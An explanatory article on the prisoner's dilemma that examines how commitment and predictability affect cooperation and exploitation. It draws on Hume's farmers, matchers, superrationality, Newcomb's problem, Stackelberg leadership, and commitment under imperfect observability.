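# Predictability and exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma

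## What does it mean to be predictable in a prisoner's dilemma?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate. Since the 1950s it has been the standard model of how cooperation fails among people who would all gain from it. One proposed remedy is for a player to commit in advance to a choice, or to a rule for choosing, and let others know. Commitment makes the player easier to predict, so others may find it safe to cooperate with him, but they may also find him easy to exploit.

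### The game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, are usually credited with discovering the game. In early 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

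Points make the structure easier to see than prison terms. In each cell of this table the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have customary letters: T (temptation) is the 5 that a lone defector gets, R (reward) is the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation, P (punishment) is the 1 that each gets from mutual defection, and S (sucker) is the 0 that a lone cooperator gets. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

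If Row expects Column to cooperate, he expects to get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he expects Column to defect, he expects to get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives him more in both cases, so he does not need to know which case he is in. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. To reason this way, Row only has to know his own payoffs; he does not have to know Column's payoffs or believe that Column is rational.

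The same result follows from the idea of an equilibrium, which Nash (1951) defined in *Non-Cooperative Games* for games with any number of players. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only his own strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If both players cooperate, either can go from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, he can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Nash included a game with this structure among his six small examples, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10. He gave its solution as the outcome in which both players lose 1, but drew no special attention to the game.

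The word "non-cooperative" in Nash's title describes the rules of a game, not the attitude of its players. His theory assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating. He contrasted this with cooperative games, in which players can form coalitions and an umpire enforces them. Later usage puts more weight on the lack of enforcement than on the lack of communication. In *Award ceremony speech*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' 1994 address honouring Nash and two other game theorists, Karl-Göran Mäler described non-cooperative theory as dealing with parties who cannot make binding agreements. On this reading, the players may talk freely, but nobody will hold them to what they say. They may still cooperate, but their cooperation has to be self-enforced, as Econlib's biography of Nash puts it, meaning that each player must have his own reason to keep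 it up.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, talk alone does not give either player a reason to cooperate. Suppose both promise to cooperate and each believes the other. Each now expects a payoff of 3 from keeping his word and 5 from breaking it. Mäler called such threats and promises empty, because the person who made them has no interest in carrying them out when the time comes. A committed player will do what he announced even when something else would give him a higher payoff, either because of his character or because he has arranged things that way.

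### Committed, predictable, cooperative

Commitment, predictability and cooperativeness are different properties, though they are easy to confuse because the honest merchant of everyday examples has all three. Commitment means binding one's future choice. Predictability is how accurately another player can forecast that choice, or the rule behind it. Cooperativeness concerns only which of the two moves a player makes.

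David Hume described a case of predictability without either of the others. Two neighbours grow corn, and one field ripens a day before the other. Both would gain if they harvested the two fields together. But the farmer whose corn ripens later foresees that his neighbour, once helped, will have no reason to return the help. So he doesn't help, his neighbour doesn't help him either, and both lose their harvests. Each farmer correctly predicts what the other will do just by assuming he is self-interested, though neither has committed himself to anything.

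The opposite case is a player who has privately sworn to cooperate with everyone. He is committed to cooperating, but a stranger who doesn't know about the oath cannot predict his move. A third player might commit to choosing his move by coin toss. Everyone can then know his rule exactly and still be wrong about his move half the time, so it matters whether a forecast is about the rule or the move.

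A player whom everyone knows to be a defector is completely predictable, yet nobody can exploit him. Exploitation here means gaining by defecting against a player who cooperates, who then gets less than he would have from mutual cooperation. In the table, the exploiter gets 5 instead of 3 and the victim gets 0 instead of 3. The best anyone can do against a known defector is to defect too, for 1 each, and anyone who cooperates with him gets 0 while he gets 5. His reputation does hurt him, because sensible partners will not cooperate with him and he will rarely get the 3, but he loses those opportunities without anyone taking advantage of him. Predictability exposes a player to exploitation only when others can predict that he will cooperate even if they defect.

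### Acts and rules

Whether others can get a predictable player's cooperation without cooperating in return depends on what he has committed himself to. He may have committed to an act ("I cooperate") or to a rule that responds to the other player ("I cooperate if you do"). The difference is easiest to see when one player moves after the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car buyer who has just paid the agreed price while the seller still holds the title. The seller can see what the buyer has done and base her own move on it.

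A second player in this position has four possible rules, because she may face two moves and can answer each in two ways. Suppose she has committed to one rule, and the first player knows which one and cares only about his own payoff.

| Second player's rule | Her reply to cooperation | Her reply to defection | First player's best move | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | 5, 0 |
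| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | 1, 1 |
| Match | cooperate | defect | cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Do the opposite | defect | cooperate | defect | 5, 0 |

The first player can predict her perfectly in every row, yet her payoff ranges from 0 to 3. "Always cooperate" and "always defect" are commitments to an act, because her reply never varies. The other two rules respond to his choice. Doing the opposite is as bad for her as always cooperating, because it rewards defection and punishes cooperation. Matching brings her 3 because she will cooperate if he does, which makes his cooperation worth 3 to him, and defect if he does, which lowers the value of his defection from 5 to 1.

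The table is based on the large assumption that she will follow her rule. Once the buyer has paid, the seller gets 3 by handing over the title and 5 by keeping it. If nothing binds her, she keeps it. The buyer can work this out beforehand, as Hume's farmers did. In the only equilibrium of the sequential game, the first player therefore defects, and the second would defect whatever the first did.

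Seeing what the other player intends does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out even a sincere, visible intention if she would benefit from ignoring it. A forecast of what she will do when she could get the 5 is stronger than one based on what she intends now, and only the stronger one is a forecast of a commitment.

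In the standard game the players move at the same time, so each can respond only to a forecast of the other's move. A *matcher* is a player who cooperates exactly when she forecasts that the other will cooperate. If she wrongly expects cooperation, the other player exploits her and she gets 0. If she wrongly expects defection, she gets 5 by defecting against someone who cooperates, and so exploits them by accident. Matchers are one kind of *conditional cooperator*, a player whose cooperation depends on what the other player does, has done or seems likely to do. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates regardless.

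### The player on the other side

The table of rules was for a first player who cares only about his own payoff, but some players care about more than that. Here, a *rival* is a player who defects whenever that gives him a higher payoff, and an *ally* is one who cooperates when he is confident of cooperation in return. If he can predict that the other player will cooperate unconditionally, a rival defects, so he gets 5 and she gets 0. An ally cooperates, and each gets 3.

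The ally thereby gives up two points, which is reasonable if the points count only money or goods and he also cares about something else, such as fairness or the other player's welfare. He acts as if he were playing a different game, the *stag hunt*, in which mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the other will cooperate. In a typical version, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a hunter does better on average by hunting the stag only if the chance that his partner will join him is greater than three in four. This gives a rough sense of how "confident" an ally must be before he cooperates. It also explains why he values a predictable partner, since her predictability removes the doubt that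 would otherwise stop him from cooperating.

The same information has a different value to a rival, who learns from it that defecting will earn him 5 rather than 1. But a rival does not always defect, because the label describes his reasons, and his move depends on the situation. If he moves first against a player he knows is bound to match his move, he cooperates, because that earns him 3 rather than 1.

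A player can be more or less predictable to others. Others can guess what an *opaque* player will do no better than chance. They can predict a *translucent* player, the philosopher David Gauthier's term, better than chance but not perfectly. A *transparent* player's intentions are completely visible. Nobody claims that human beings are transparent, though firms and governments that have to deliberate in public may come closer to it than individuals do.

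A player also has more to lose by cheating if he will meet the other player again. In a repeated game, the *continuation probability* δ is the chance after each round that another round follows. At δ = 0 the players play a single game, and at δ = 0.9 they can expect to play ten rounds in all. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) argued that players who do not know which round will be the last have both an incentive and an opportunity to build cooperation on reciprocity. The prospect of further rounds is usually called the "shadow of the future".

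### A trader who always delivers

Ordinary exchange has the structure of the dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Suppose each values the other's cap at 3 and their own at 1. Swapping is then worth 3 to each, keeping their own caps is worth 1, having both caps is worth 4, and having none is worth 0. If no court or police officer enforces the swap, each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does.

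Now suppose everyone knows that a trader always delivers. One customer has bought from her every month for years and pays when the goods arrive. He asks for no contract or guarantee because he knows what she will do, and she spends nothing on lawyers or debt collectors. Each gets 3 every month. Then a traveller orders on the same terms, takes the goods and leaves without paying. He predicted her behaviour just as accurately as the regular customer did, but he gets 5 and she gets 0.

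The obvious difference between the two men is that only the customer is coming back. People tend to tip better in restaurants near home than in distant ones, perhaps because they may meet the staff again. But the customer's return does not by itself protect the trader. If she delivers whatever happens, he could stop paying next month and still get the goods. He may keep paying because he is an ally, or because he suspects that she is not an unconditional cooperator and delivers only to people who pay. He cannot tell which rule she follows from their years of good trade, because both rules would have produced the same record. In computer tournaments, a tit-for-tat player, who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, likewise cannot distinguish between opponents who never defect first.

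The two rules lead to different actions only when somebody fails to pay. If the regular customer doesn't pay, a trader who delivers only to people who pay can stop delivering to him. She can't do this with the stranger, because his payment is due after her delivery and they won't trade again. She can make her delivery depend on his conduct only by predicting what he will do and acting on that prediction.

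## Does it matter in a single game whether the other player can predict you?

In a single prisoner's dilemma where both players move at the same time, a selfish player does better by defecting whether or not she can predict the other player's move. So a known cooperator isn't exploited by such a player because she can see his cooperation coming. Suppose Column is selfish and thinks there is a chance p that Row will cooperate. She expects 3p points from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting. She therefore expects to gain 1 + p points by defecting, which is 1 point if she is sure that Row will defect, 1.5 if she has no idea, and 2 if she is sure that he will cooperate. A better forecast only makes her estimate of this gain more accurate.

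An unconditional cooperator therefore gets 0 against her whether or not she can predict his move. Hiding his intentions would not help him, because he loses by cooperating.

In other games, it helps a great deal to predict the other player. Binmore's *Game Theory* (2007) begins with Matching Pennies, in which Alice and Bob each show a coin. Alice wins if the faces match, and Bob wins if they differ. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty play a version of this game when Holmes chooses the station where he will leave his train and Moriarty chooses the station where he will wait for him. Moriarty's best move depends on what Holmes does, so if he could predict Holmes, he would catch him every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival's best move is to defect whatever you do, so predicting you doesn't help them choose.

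This changes if she can refuse to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional version of the game with a third move, staying out, which gives both players a payoff between P and R. Suppose this payoff is 2 and Row has decided to play. A rival who expects him to defect stays out, because 2 is better than 1. If she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is above one in four, she plays and defects. Predictability therefore hurts a cooperator here, because he gets 0 from a rival who is sure of him and would have got 2 from one who doubted him enough to stay out. The traveller who took the trader's goods without paying exploited her predictability in this sense if he chose her because he knew she would deliver.

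### Players who respond to a forecast

Once both are playing, a forecast of Row's move can change Column's move only if she would cooperate in some cases and not in others. Suppose she is a matcher, who wants to make the same move as Row. Row commits to a move before the game, and Column sees signs of which move he chose, perhaps in what he has said or how he has treated other people. Her forecast is right with probability x, whichever move he has chosen.

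If Row has bound himself to cooperate, she foresees this with probability x and cooperates, and he gets 3. Otherwise she defects and he gets 0. He therefore expects 3x. If he has bound himself to defect, she foresees that with probability x and defects, and he gets 1. Otherwise she cooperates by mistake and he gets 5. He therefore expects x + 5(1 − x), or 5 − 4x. Cooperating pays better when

3x > 5 − 4x, which means x > 5/7, or about 0.71.

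With other payoffs, the threshold is (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). A defector does better than a cooperator by T − S, which is 5 points here, when Column's forecast is wrong, and a cooperator does better by R − P, which is only 2 points, when it is right. Column therefore has to be right often enough for the 2 points to outweigh the 5. A matcher who forecasts correctly 60 per cent of the time still gives Row a reason to defect, so it isn't enough for Row to be translucent. If the temptation were 4 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to two thirds.

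Against a matcher, a cooperator gains from being predictable. His expected payoff rises from 2.4 to 3 as the accuracy of her predictions rises from 0.8 to 1, while a defector's falls from 1.8 to 1.

Row's calculation depends on there being people who, unlike rivals, will settle for 3 points when they could have 5.

### Matchers and defectors together

Row will often not know what kind of player he faces. Suppose that a share m of the people he might meet are matchers and the rest always defect, and that he has to choose one move for all of them. If he cooperates, he gets 3x on average from matchers and nothing from defectors, so he expects 3mx. If he defects, he expects m(5 − 4x) + (1 − m). Cooperating is better when

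m > 1 / (7x − 4).

| Matchers' accuracy (x) | Cooperating with a matcher | Defecting against a matcher | Share of matchers above which cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1 (never pays) |

If matchers forecast perfectly, an unconditional cooperator can gain from cooperating even when he meets almost two defectors for every matcher. At an accuracy of 0.8, he needs five matchers for every three defectors to break even. So a fairly small loss of accuracy can make cooperation unprofitable even when most people are willing to return it.

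Unconditional cooperation is harder for Row to justify when other players also cooperate unconditionally, because defecting gains him 2 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 1 against a defector. If unconditional cooperators make up a share u of the population, the required share of matchers rises to (1 + u) / (7x − 4). With perfect matchers and a fifth of the population cooperating unconditionally, Row needs more than 40 per cent of the population to be matchers, compared with more than a third if no one else cooperates unconditionally.

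A player who can also predict the others can do better than this. Suppose again that the population consists only of matchers and defectors, that the matchers forecast perfectly, and that a newcomer can tell the two kinds apart. She cooperates with matchers and defects against defectors, so she expects 3m + (1 − m), or 1 + 2m, where m is the share of matchers. An unconditional cooperator expects 3m and an unconditional defector expects 1. If half the population are matchers, the newcomer expects 2, the cooperator 1.5 and the defector 1. She does better than both in any population that contains both kinds, because each of them makes the same move against everyone.

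But she has to be a good judge of people. If half of them are matchers, she must judge their type correctly more than two times in three to do better than someone who always cooperates. If nine in ten are matchers, she must be right about 95 per cent of the time, because nearly all her mistakes then lose her a willing partner. It is unclear what two players like her would do if they met, since each one's move would depend on the other's. The same problem arises for computer programs that read each other's code.

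### Playing against a copy

Some philosophers think that Row can have a reason to cooperate even if Column makes no forecast, because the two players think alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme case of an accomplice who is an exact replica, wired so that the two always do the same thing. The only possible outcomes then seem to be mutual cooperation, which gives Row 3, and mutual defection, which gives Row 1, so Row should apparently cooperate.

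The argument also works without an exact replica. Let x now be the probability that Column makes the same choice as Row, whichever choice that is. Row's expected payoff is 3x if he cooperates and 5 − 4x if he defects. These are the same formulas as for the matcher, so the threshold is again 5/7.

But the probabilities mean something different here. When Row bound himself in advance, he helped to cause the matcher's forecast, which caused her move. With a replica, his choice has no effect on her move and is only evidence of what she is likely to do, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but doesn't cause it.

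Decision theorists disagree about whether evidence of this kind should count. In *evidential decision theory*, a player weighs each outcome by its probability given his choice, so Row should cooperate with anyone similar enough to him. In *causal decision theory*, he considers only what his choice could cause. Row can't affect Column's move, so he should assign her cooperation the same probability, q, for either of his moves. As in the rival's calculation, his expected payoff is then 3q if he cooperates and 1 + 4q if he defects, so he defects whatever q is.

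Evidential theorists can say that people who follow their advice tend to do better. Among players matched with near-copies of themselves, most cooperators get 3 and most defectors get 1. Causal theorists can answer that each of those cooperators would have got more if he alone had defected. Both claims are true, but they don't settle which comparison a player should make when he chooses.

Leslie (1991) defended acting on the correlation. He imagined having an exact double in another half of the universe. If he throws a stone, his double throws one too, so he can kill a bird there by throwing a stone here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing". He accepted that it isn't true causation but thought it just as good for getting things done. His argument is most persuasive when the double cannot fail to do the same. Two people alike enough to pass the 5/7 threshold may still choose differently more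 than a quarter of the time.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) by considering how *superrational* players reason. Such players assume that everyone who reasons as well as they do will reach the same answer to the same problem, and they look for the answer that would be best if everyone adopted it. If two such players each cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² points. This is highest when p = 1, so they cooperate for certain.

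Superrational players don't always choose the same move, though. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram, provided nobody else does. If all of them send one, or none do, nobody gets anything. The best common policy is for each to send a telegram with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one arrives.

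In passages quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hofstadter claimed that reasoning is universal, so if it leads him to cooperate, it will lead other rational thinkers to cooperate too. Critics suspected him of believing that his choice could somehow control other people's, but he denied any "mystical kind of causality". A superrational player therefore cooperates only if he believes the other player reasons the same way. He defects against someone he takes to be an ordinary game theorist, and he gets 0 if he mistakes a rival for a fellow superrational thinker.

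### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually discuss the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory through *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A player sees a transparent box with a thousand dollars in it and an opaque box that contains either a million dollars or nothing. He may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take it alone, and has left it empty if she predicted that he would take both. People who would take one box point out that players who do so usually become rich. People who would take both say that the million is already there or it isn't, so taking both gets the player a thousand dollars more either way.

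In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that each prisoner in the dilemma faces Newcomb's problem. He replaced the prison sentences with money. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or decline it, and if he declines, his partner gets a million. If both decline, each gets a million. If both take the money, each gets a thousand. If only one takes it, he gets $1,001,000 and his partner gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the thousand is defecting.

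Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars. He may also get a million, but nothing he does now can affect whether he gets it. He gets the million only if his partner declines the thousand, whereas a player in Newcomb's problem gets it only if a predictor forecasts that he himself will decline the thousand.

Lewis closed this gap by dropping the parts of the predictor's role that he considered inessential. The predictor doesn't have to make her prediction first, as long as the player can't influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process takes place whose result could support one. A good way to predict what a person will do would be to build a replica of him, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica most readily available to a prisoner is his partner, another person in the same situation.

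Even a poor replica can make evidential and causal reasoning lead to different choices. Lewis showed that this happens once the player thinks the predictive process is right, on average, more than (1 + r)/2 of the time, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005. The general formula for matchers gives the same number when applied to his payoffs. The threshold is much lower than 5/7 because his prisoners gain so little by defecting compared with what each gains if the other cooperates. Below the threshold, both kinds of reasoning lead to defection.

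Lewis would take the thousand in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma, however similar the two prisoners were. He thought the connection mattered because it meant people could not dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy. Prisoner's dilemmas are common, so if he was right, the conflict between evidence and causation is common too.

Row can remove this conflict by committing early enough. If Column is a matcher who hasn't yet made her forecast, Row can influence it by binding himself to cooperate, so even a causal theorist should do so when Column's accuracy is above 5/7. If she has already made her forecast and Row is still free to choose, he faces Newcomb's problem, and a causal theorist would defect. Binding himself early makes no difference if Column is a replica who never looks at him.

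### Is it still the same game?

Binmore, an economist, calls the argument from similarity the "fallacy of the twins". He grants that it would work for genetically identical twins if the question were which genetically determined behaviour best promotes their fitness, but that game has only one player. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob choose independently, so Alice can't assume that Bob will do whatever she does. Binmore adds that one of Bob's two choices is irrational, and Bob is supposed to be rational, so he won't make that choice even if Alice does. In his view, even a partial correlation between the players' choices would mean that they aren't choosing independently and so aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma.

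He illustrates the causal point with voting. Suppose that 10,000 people think and feel exactly as Alice does. If she stays at home, none of them will change their plans, so she has no reason to count their votes along with hers when she decides whether voting is worth the trouble.

In *Why all the fuss*, Binmore (2015) compares this kind of reasoning to his mother's question about what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did. As a child he would silently reply that he wasn't everybody. He allows that what everybody is doing can sometimes be a very good reason to do the same, but he denies that a player should choose by imagining that everybody will copy him.

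The objection about independence is less convincing than the one about voting. Two people with the same upbringing may tend to make the same choice although neither influences the other. Their choices are then correlated but causally independent, and Lewis assumed only causal independence. He noted that players can resemble each other in their irrationality as well as in their rationality. Binmore can reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games without any correlation, but a player who thinks that his partner resembles him still has to decide what to do.

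Binmore also rejects Newcomb's problem as contradictory. It requires that Alice choose after Bob, that Bob know what she will choose, and that she have more than one choice, and he argues that no game can meet all three conditions. This objection applies to a perfect predictor but not to one who is right 51 per cent of the time, and Lewis needed even less accuracy than that. Binmore replies that changing the odds cannot make a dominated strategy the best choice. Causal theorists would agree and evidential theorists would not, so his reply leaves their original disagreement unresolved.

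### Doubts about the analogy

Others accept that both puzzles make sense but doubt that they are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez as holding this view. Hurley suggested that cooperation appeals to people in the prisoner's dilemma because the two players together can bring about an outcome they would both agree on. Someone choosing between boxes has no such partner, though he may be drawn to the single box because he wrongly feels that he has one. This may explain why cooperating with a like-minded person seems more sensible than passing up a thousand dollars, but not what a prisoner should do if he doubts that his partner will cooperate.

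Bermúdez objected that prisoners in a real dilemma must take all four outcomes seriously. If they are almost certain to choose alike, they can ignore the two outcomes in which they choose differently, and the dilemma disappears. This is a fair criticism of the example with exact replicas, but Lewis's argument also covers players who predict each other only slightly better than chance. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players at the threshold choose differently two times in seven, so they must still take all four outcomes seriously.

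Bermúdez also pointed out that a prisoner's partner has interests of her own and is working out what to do, whereas the predictor has no stake in the money. This difference would matter more if Lewis had claimed that the predictor and the partner face the same problem, but he compared each prisoner only with the person choosing the boxes.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, took a position in between. He argued that some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems and others aren't, depending on why a player expects the other to do the same as he does. Suppose that Row is almost sure to cooperate because of a promise to his mother, and that Column is almost sure to cooperate because of her religion. Row can be confident that their moves will match. But if he decided to defect, he would learn nothing about her religion and would still expect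 her to cooperate. The evidential argument for cooperating doesn't apply here, because it requires Row's decision to be evidence of Column's.

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, noticed that the dilemma is a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. He proposed a way out in which both players' choices are predictable, but one player leads and the other follows. If the follower predicts the leader's move well enough and matches it, the leader has an ordinary causal reason to commit to cooperating, though not if the follower is a rival.

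## Who gains when only one side can be predicted?

Suppose Row can commit to a move, and Column, his rival, sees it before choosing her own. In the prisoner's dilemma, she defects whatever he commits to, so he can get at most 1 point, by defecting too. If he instead commits to cooperating with probability q, she still defects, and his expected score is 1 − q, which is highest when q is zero.

A visible commitment can help Row only if it changes what Column does.

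### Binding the player who moves last

When the players move in turn, the result depends on who commits. If the second mover is known to match the first mover's choice, the first cooperates and both get 3. But if the first mover has committed to cooperating, the second can defect without losing his cooperation, so she gets 5 and he gets 0.

Hume's farmers are in this position. The farmer whose corn ripens later has to help first, on the day his neighbour's corn is ripe. If he swears to help whatever his neighbour does, his neighbour can accept the help and stay at home the next day. The neighbour is the one whose oath would save both harvests, because he will already have what he wanted when his turn to help comes.

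The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such oaths in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). On his account, a promise or a threat commits the speaker to something he would rather not do when the time comes. The neighbour's oath to repay help is a promise, because he will lose 2 points by keeping it. If he adds that he won't help a man who hasn't helped him, that is only a warning, since he would have no reason to help such a man anyway. A speaker has to keep a promise if it succeeds in influencing the other person, but has to carry out a threat only if it fails.

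Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with the idea that a commitment gives its maker an advantage only if it is irreversible and the other player reliably learns of it. The neighbour might meet both conditions by leaving his horse in the other farmer's barn until he has done his share of the work. If the horse is worth more to him than the 2 points he could gain by staying at home, the other farmer can count on him to do his share.

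A second mover who can bind himself like this can get more than 3 points. Suppose the neighbour commits to repaying help with a probability of only 0.4, and to giving none if he receives none. The other farmer expects 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points, from helping and 1 from not helping, so he helps. The neighbour expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5, or 4.2 points. By lowering the probability towards one third, he can raise his own payoff to almost 4.33 and reduce the other farmer's to almost 1. Here the predictable player exploits the one who predicts him. This only works if the other farmer can check the probability and cares only about his own points, because a prouder man might refuse to help on these terms.

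### Chicken, the stag hunt and Matching Pennies

Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the effect of being predictable. Swapping P and S in the prisoner's dilemma produces Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve, which counts as cooperating, or go straight. A collision is worth 0 to each driver, and a driver who swerves alone gets 1. Swapping T and R instead produces a version of the stag hunt. Two players who hunt the stag together get 5 each, and one who hunts hares while the other waits for the stag gets 3. In Matching Pennies, the loser pays the winner 1 point.

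| Game | Visible player's commitment | Other player's best reply | Payoffs (visible player, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | 0, 5 |
| | defect | defect | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | swerve | go straight | 1, 5 |
| | go straight | swerve | 5, 1 |
| Stag hunt | hunt the stag | hunt the stag | 5, 5 |
| | hunt hares | hunt hares | 1, 1 |
| Matching Pennies | heads, or tails | the winning face | −1, 1 |
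| | toss the coin | either face | 0, 0 on average |

If neither driver in Chicken can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves one time in three and expects about 1.67 points. A driver who has visibly removed his steering wheel does much better, because the other driver must choose between 1 point and a collision. A driver with a reputation for swerving does worse, because his opponent can drive straight and get 5 points.

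In the stag hunt, a known cooperator helps both players, because her partner can be sure she will join him. She has no reason to let him down, since she would then get 3 instead of 5.

A player of Matching Pennies wants to hide his move but doesn't need to hide his method. If Bob knows that Alice will choose by tossing her coin, he still wins only half the time. If he knows that she shows heads 60 per cent of the time, he can win 60 per cent of the time, and she loses an average of 0.2 points per game.

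### The leader's advantage

Economists call the player who commits the *leader* and the player who replies the *follower*. The idea goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that one of two competing firms can raise its profit by committing to a larger output than it would choose if both decided at the same time. *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) gives a small example in which each firm has two possible outputs.

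| | Follower keeps normal output | Follower cuts output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps normal output** | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| **Leader expands** | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does, and each firm gets 6. If the leader expands first and the follower sees it, the follower cuts her output because that gives her 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 7. Expanding is a dominated move, like cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but the leader gains by committing to it because the commitment changes the follower's reply.

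He can do even better by committing to expand with a set probability. She will cut her output as long as that probability is above two thirds. If it is just above two thirds, he gets 7 when he expands and 10 when he doesn't, an average of almost 8.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, studied two-player games in which the leader commits to such a lottery and the follower learns the probabilities and makes her best reply. They proved that, except in games with coincidental ties between payoffs, the leader has a single equilibrium payoff, which is at least as high as anything he could get in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. It is also at least as high as anything he could get in a correlated equilibrium, where the players act on signals from a shared source such as a traffic light. When there are ties, he may have a range of possible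 payoffs, and the comparison holds only between the ranges.

The result depends on the leader being able to randomise. If he had to name a single move in Matching Pennies, he would lose a point by leading. The follower must also see only the odds, not the outcome of the lottery. Only the leader gains the advantage. In the example with two firms, the follower's payoff falls from 6 to 2. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) reported in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that most of the conclusions fail with three or more players.

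The leader can gain nothing from commitment, as in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma. A theorem in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) helps explain why. Ties aside, if the leader's best commitment is to a single move, that move and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If they didn't, the leader could do better by committing to play a better move occasionally, but too rarely to change the follower's reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

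### Commitments that others may misread

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the leader loses his advantage if there is even a slight chance that the follower will misread his commitment. Suppose the follower in the two-firm example is certain that the leader has expanded. If she then receives a report that he hasn't, she takes it for a mistake and cuts her output anyway. But if she ignores the reports, he would do better to keep his normal output and get 10. She would then be wrong to be certain, so this can't be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium left is that of the simultaneous game, in which each firm gets 6.

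Bagwell's result assumes that the follower could receive any signal after any move by the leader, so no signal rules out a move. It also assumes that she has exactly one best reply to each of his moves. The result covers only *pure* strategies, in which neither player chooses at random.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected to Bagwell's restriction to pure strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, his game also has an equilibrium in which players randomise and the leader keeps nearly all of his advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example and found one of this kind whenever the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate. When the signal is 99 per cent accurate, the leader makes the commitment 99 per cent of the time. Because he occasionally doesn't,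 a signal that he hasn't committed may be correct, and the follower acts on it about half the time. This is enough to deter the leader from abandoning the commitment more often.

The same reasoning applies to Hume's farmers. Suppose the neighbour can make himself either a matcher or a defector, and the other farmer hears a report about which he is. If the other farmer is already certain that the neighbour is a matcher, he will ignore a report to the contrary, so the neighbour would do better as a defector. Neither farmer therefore helps in a pure-strategy equilibrium. But if reports are right more than two thirds of the time, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which the neighbour is more likely than not to be a matcher. When reports are right 99 per cent of the time, the neighbour in this equilibrium is a matcher 98 per cent of the time and expects 2.99 points.

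Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens argued that rational players would settle on the one that preserves the leader's advantage. Oechssler and Schlag, whose work Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer discuss, found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they examined led to the equilibrium without that advantage.

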